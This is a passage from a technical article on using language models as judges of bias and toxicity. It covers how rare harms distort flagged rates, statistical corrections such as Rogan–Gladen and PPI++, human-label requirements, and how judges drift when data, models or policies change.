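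This is the best evidence so far that models overlook some of the stereotypes they reproduce, but it is indirect. The differences were at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the overlap concerns broad traits rather than particular stereotypes. A more direct test would compare each model's ratings of the harmful associations in its own stories with its ratings of those that only other models produced. If the model underrated its own associations more than the others, even though people rated both equally, that would be strong evidence that it overlooks the stereotypes it reproduces.

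Models can also make assumptions about groups when judging text. In *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*, Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 model versions 2,457 prejudiced texts and asked what kind of person would find each one acceptable. The prompts didn't describe the person, so the right answer was "Unknown". GPT-5.1 with reasoning named at least one demographic trait for 83% of the texts. Qwen 3.5 35B almost always answered "Unknown", so the error is avoidable.

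Some guesses were predictable, such as naming men for texts against women. Others are harder to explain as reasoning. For texts attacking Muslims, 44% of responses named Muslims as the people who would accept them, which suggests that the models were reacting to the word itself. The question does invite a guess, and reminding the models that they could answer "Unknown" substantially reduced GPT-5.1's errors. The experiment didn't test whether the models themselves would call a prejudiced text acceptable, so it shows that judges make assumptions about groups, but not that these assumptions cause them to miss stereotypes.

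Asking a model about its own prejudices is a poor substitute for such tests. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) had models reflect on stereotypes in their own output. The models rejected the stereotypes when asked directly but reproduced them strongly in indirect tasks. Both tendencies were stronger in larger models and in those with more training data.

Annotators can miss the same stereotypes as the judge, and then comparing the judge with their labels won't show the error. About 90% of the British raters in *StereoTales* were white, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn that the raters may have missed stereotypes that are harmful in other countries. If annotators mark a stereotype as harmless, tuning teaches the judge to do the same, and agreement rises. To detect this, a developer needs some labels from people who belong to the stereotyped groups, and should report the judge's misses on those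 items separately.

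## From verdicts to reported rates: rare harms, changing data and retuning

A developer usually cares more about a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are toxic, than about any single verdict. A judge that agrees well with people on a benchmark can still give a badly wrong rate if the harm is rare in practice.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are toxic, a true rate of 1%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 (it flags 90% of toxic replies) and a specificity of 0.95 (it passes 95% of acceptable ones). It flags 90 toxic replies and 495 acceptable ones, or 585 in total. The flagged rate is therefore 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged replies are toxic.

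The same judge would look excellent on a benchmark with 500 toxic and 500 acceptable replies. It would flag 450 of the toxic replies and 25 of the acceptable ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. Only the base rate, the true share of toxic replies, differs between the two cases.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop on the social network Bluesky. Four models applied the platform's rules to 1,000 posts that its own moderation system had labelled. People judged 83.7% of these posts unsafe, and the models' precision was 0.87 or 0.88. On 1,000 random posts, of which people judged 2.7% unsafe, precision fell to between 0.31 and 0.55. The lower base rate wasn't the only cause, because the models also caught a smaller share of the unsafe posts (58% to 67%, down from at least 96%). The random-sample figures are rough because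 fewer than 30 of those posts were unsafe.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $p$ the flagged rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The judge's flags consist of toxic replies it caught and acceptable ones it wrongly flagged:

$$p=s\,\theta+(1-c)(1-\theta)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives $(0.0585+0.95-1)/(0.90+0.95-1)=0.01$, the true rate.

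The correction works only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. With a specificity of 0.94 instead of 0.95, the same flagged rate gives an impossible true rate of −0.2%, and with 0.96 it gives 2.2%. False alarms make up 4.95 percentage points of the flagged rate, so an error of one point in estimating them is as large as the true rate itself.

The error rates also have to be measured on the same kind of output as the flagged rate they are used to correct. The Bluesky results imply that Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about two thirds of the acceptable posts in the platform-labelled set, probably because many were borderline. On random posts, it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the acceptable ones. A developer who used the specificity from the platform-labelled set to correct the flagged rate on random posts would get a rate far below zero.

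A judge with low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of deployed AI agents that caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing. The correction can't produce a useful estimate from that zero, so the true rate could have been low or high.

### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know only which of two models is less toxic. As in the career-advice example, a judge with the same error rates for both models will understate the difference between them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by $s+c-1$, which is 0.85 for the toxicity judge. If one model has a true rate of 1% and another 2%, the judge flags 5.85% and 6.70% of their replies, so a doubling of toxicity looks like an increase of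 about 15%. The developer would need about 6,300 verdicts per model to make the 95% margin smaller than the difference, compared with 1,100 from a perfect judge.

Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which ranks them in the same order as $s+c-1$. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs broke a rule. Judge A had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, while Judge B had 0.57 and 0.92. B scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A, which they call the better judge, scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

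This advice can fail for rarer harms. At a base rate of 1%, Judge B would need about 10% fewer outputs than Judge A to detect the same small difference between two models, because its fewer false alarms add less noise. A developer tuning a judge for a rare harm may need a metric that weights specificity more heavily than balanced accuracy does.

All of this assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate for both models. Suppose both have a true toxicity rate of 1%, but the second uses the word "you" more often, and the judge's specificity on its replies is 0.94 instead of 0.95. The judge then flags 6.84% of those replies. If the developer corrects this figure with the first model's specificity, the second model's toxicity rate appears to be 2.2%, more than twice its true rate.

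Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with real answers. Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the raw verdicts of a Mistral Large judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both results with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers ($s+c-1=0.09$) and somewhat better on Qwen's (0.38).

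This judge was unusually poor, and its task was to check answers, not detect toxicity. But the shared correction also went in the wrong direction in mathematics, where the judge was better and the two models were nearly equal. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with confidence intervals, which requires labelling outputs from both models.

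### How many human labels are needed

A developer with $m$ human labels could use them to measure the judge's errors, or could ignore the judge and report the share of those $m$ outputs that people called toxic. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compare the two. If people label a random sample and verdicts are unlimited, the variances are approximately

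$$\text{people only: }\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\qquad\text{corrected judge: }\frac{(1-\theta)\,c(1-c)+\theta\,s(1-s)}{m\,(s+c-1)^2}$$

In the example, these are $0.0099/m$ and $0.066/m$, so the corrected judge needs almost seven times as many labels for the same precision. At a true rate of 1%, with the sensitivity still at 0.90, the judge would need a specificity of about 0.993 for correcting its verdicts to be a better use of the labels.

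Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The corrected estimate did not have a lower variance than human labels alone for any of the seven. It did for GPT-4.1-mini on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Newer estimators use the human labels both to measure the rate directly and to measure the judge's errors. One of them, PPI++ (from "prediction-powered inference"), starts from the share of labelled outputs that people called toxic, and then adjusts it according to whether the labelled sample looks typical to the judge. Suppose people call 1.2% of 1,000 labelled replies toxic. The judge flags 7.0% of those replies but only 5.85% of all replies, so the sample probably contains slightly too many toxic ones. PPI++ moves the estimate down by a fraction of that difference:

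$$1.2\%+0.15\times(5.85\%-7.0\%)\approx1.03\%$$

The weight of 0.15 minimises variance in this example. It is low because most of the judge's flags are false alarms. An earlier version of the method gave the judge a fixed weight of 1, which here would produce a much less precise estimate than ignoring the judge.

This table gives the approximate number of human labels needed for a 95% margin of the stated size, using the same judge and unlimited verdicts:

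| True rate | Margin | People only | Corrected judge | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±5 points | 380 | 150 | 110 |
| 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,500 | 10,000 | 1,300 |

Combining human labels with an automated judge's verdicts saves more than 70% of the human work when half the outputs are toxic, but only about 13% when 1% are. The judge therefore reduces the need for human labels least when the harm is rare, although it can still flag toxic replies for people to examine.

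Even rarer failures may not appear in a sample at all. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 outputs from each model studied typically contained no failure, which is compatible with any rate up to about 0.15%. The paper's method measures failures in less safe variants of the model, where they are common enough to count, and extrapolates the trend to the model itself. One such estimate came within a factor of about 2.5 of direct counts, partly by luck.

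### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose an estimator for developers with few labels. It uses maximum likelihood to estimate the true rate, the judge's sensitivity and the judge's false-positive rate (one minus specificity) together. Each combination of these three values implies how often people and the judge should agree on the labelled outputs, and how often the judge should flag the rest. The estimate is the combination that makes the observed counts most probable.

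With few labels, this search can return implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict both error rates to 75% credible intervals computed from the labels. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labelled replies are toxic, and the judge correctly flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 50 of the other 990. The method would then allow only sensitivities of roughly 71% to 94% and false-positive rates of roughly 4% to 6%.

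They tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe replies from a small chatbot. It reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance between estimate and truth) by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is about the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced the error by more than 30% in one test with few labels.

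The restriction can also introduce statistical bias, a systematic error in the estimate, if the true error rates lie outside the allowed ranges. For rare harms, the false-positive rate matters most. When the true rate of harm is 1%, an error in the assumed false-positive rate distorts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

The estimators also respond differently when the true rate changes after people have labelled their sample. PPI++ needs labels from outputs with the current rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use older labels, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The Bluesky results show how much these can vary from one set of posts to another.

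### When the data change after tuning

The sixth premise was that the data, the labeling standard and the judge model do not change after tuning. Kleinkop and colleagues use the term "judge drift" for when a judge agrees less with people as the outputs it evaluates change, even if the judge itself stays the same. They tested whether repeated tuning could correct it.

Their judges scored streams of 500 replies from FairBotBench, the shop-chatbot dataset described earlier. According to the appendix, the judges scored them for social bias, defined as stereotypes, including positive ones, and "a lack of neutrality". The system received the average of three human ratings after each reply and retuned the prompt after replies 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only the replies seen so far.

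The two configurations that were cost-effective on both judge models were versions of a simple method called Rubric Synthesis. A stronger model reads recent replies with their ratings and writes twelve new scoring rubrics. The system tests these and the current rubric on a small batch and keeps the best.

Kleinkop and colleagues imitated drift by arranging some streams so that the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after reply 214. The table shows how much lower a GPT-5.4-nano judge's error was with tuning than with the untuned prompt, as a median of three runs. A negative figure means the tuned judge did worse. "Low-First" and "Split" are the paper's names for two kinds of stream.

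| Part of the stream | Rubric Synthesis, Low-First (%) | Rubric Synthesis, Split (%) | GEPA plus examples, Low-First (%) | GEPA plus examples, Split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 58.0 | 55.2 | 50.6 | 56.7 |
| Just after the change | −12.1 | −77.7 | 20.5 | 13.7 |
| After the next retuning | 10.8 | −106.4 | 25.9 | 23.5 |
| After the last retuning | 24.9 | 35.8 | 27.0 | 19.3 |

On the Low-First streams, Rubric Synthesis went from 58.0% better than the untuned prompt to 12.1% worse, then recovered to 24.9% better. The recovery after the first retuning came from the untuned prompt doing worse on the later replies. The tuned judge didn't improve, as its average error on the five-point scale was 0.66 points just after the change and 0.69 after that retuning.

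On the Split streams, the first retuning left the judge with more than twice the error of the untuned prompt. The choice of data may explain this. By default, the system wrote new prompts using replies received since the previous tuning, and compared them on the batch before that. At reply 265, half of the replies used for writing came from after the change, but all of those used for comparison came from before it, so the optimiser would tend to keep a prompt that suited the old data.

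GEPA followed by a search for good examples, however, stayed ahead of the untuned prompt throughout. On a third kind of stream, Rubric Synthesis did better after the change than before it. By the end, every combination of tuning method and judge model was ahead of the untuned prompt, though most hadn't regained their earlier lead.

Retuning whenever recent errors grew too large also helped. With a window of 20 replies and a sensitive trigger, the Rubric Synthesis judge's error over the whole Low-First stream was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. However, the judge needed more rounds of tuning.

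These experiments gave the system immediate and complete feedback, which Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A developer who had three human ratings for every reply would have little need for a judge. Real feedback arrives late, covers few replies and may be wrong. These limits matter more when harms are rare. If 1% of replies are toxic, a window of 20 labelled replies has an 82% chance of containing no toxic ones, so the trigger would seldom detect that the judge had started to miss them.

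### When the judge changes

Replacing the judge model can change scores even more abruptly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), researchers replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system for scoring proposals, without changing the prompt or threshold. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked selection changed.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish such a change from a change in the outputs. The developer keeps a fixed set of human-labelled "anchor" items and regularly has the judge rescore them. Since the items and labels never change, any lasting shift in the anchor scores must come from the judge. But anchors can't detect the kind of drift that Kleinkop and colleagues studied, in which the judge stays the same and new outputs expose its weaknesses. Detecting that drift requires fresh labels on recent outputs.

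Retuning also changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A developer who retunes a toxicity judge but still corrects its verdicts with the old error rates may report a change in toxicity that comes only from the judge's new prompt. Running the retuned judge on existing labelled items is enough to update the error rates, provided that the optimiser didn't use those items and they still resemble current outputs.

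### When the rules change

A policy change can make old labels wrong. If a platform starts to allow insults between friends, a judge tuned on the old labels will keep flagging them. The simplest fix is to edit the policy in the judge's prompt, but this works only if the judge follows the new text.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with judges of AI agents' behaviour. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, four small models changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeating the question did. Weng and colleagues describe these two effects as comparable, but their figures suggest that the judges respond much more strongly to changes in meaning.

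A 9% effect from wording matters when the harm appears in 1% of outputs. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so verdicts on ordinary cases would probably change less. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no extra changes from rewording.

Removing a single rule is a stricter test. *LPG* (2026) took cases that broke a policy and deleted only the rules they broke, so the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% with its reasoning switched on. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to enforce custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a similar weakness in image judges, which often recognised risky content but didn't reliably follow a changed policy.

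In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 models judge the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. The rules for shopping reviews forbade all insults, while those for a live esports chat allowed most. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even when the rules allow them.

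A lower base rate could also explain the drop in precision. Fewer texts break a more permissive set of rules, which lowers precision even if the judge applies both sets equally well. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 would have a precision of 0.75 if 40% of the texts broke the rules, and 0.53 if 20% did. Specificity figures for each set of rules would show how much of the drop came from the judge.

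Complicated policies cause more errors. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list every rule that a conversation broke, using policies with about 20 rules on average. GPT-5.5, the best of them, got the list exactly right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or conditions for others, and 12.9% when the policy used an invented framework with unfamiliar terms. This is a demanding measure, because a judge that was right about 97% of individual rules would get a list of 20 entirely right only 54% of the time. But by the same calculation, 12.9% corresponds to about 90% per rule, so unfamiliar policies still caused many more errors.

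More detailed rules can still help. In the Bluesky study, adding specific enforcement rules to short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. For the best model, prompts with past moderation decisions as examples did about as well but cost roughly three times as much. When a policy changes, someone also has to find and relabel the examples that reflect the old rules.

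Even if a judge follows the new policy perfectly, its rates won't be comparable with the old ones. If the flagged rate falls from 3% to 2% in the month that a platform relaxes its rules, the model may not have improved. To find out, the developer can save a sample of outputs from before the change and have people and the judge reassess it under the new rules.
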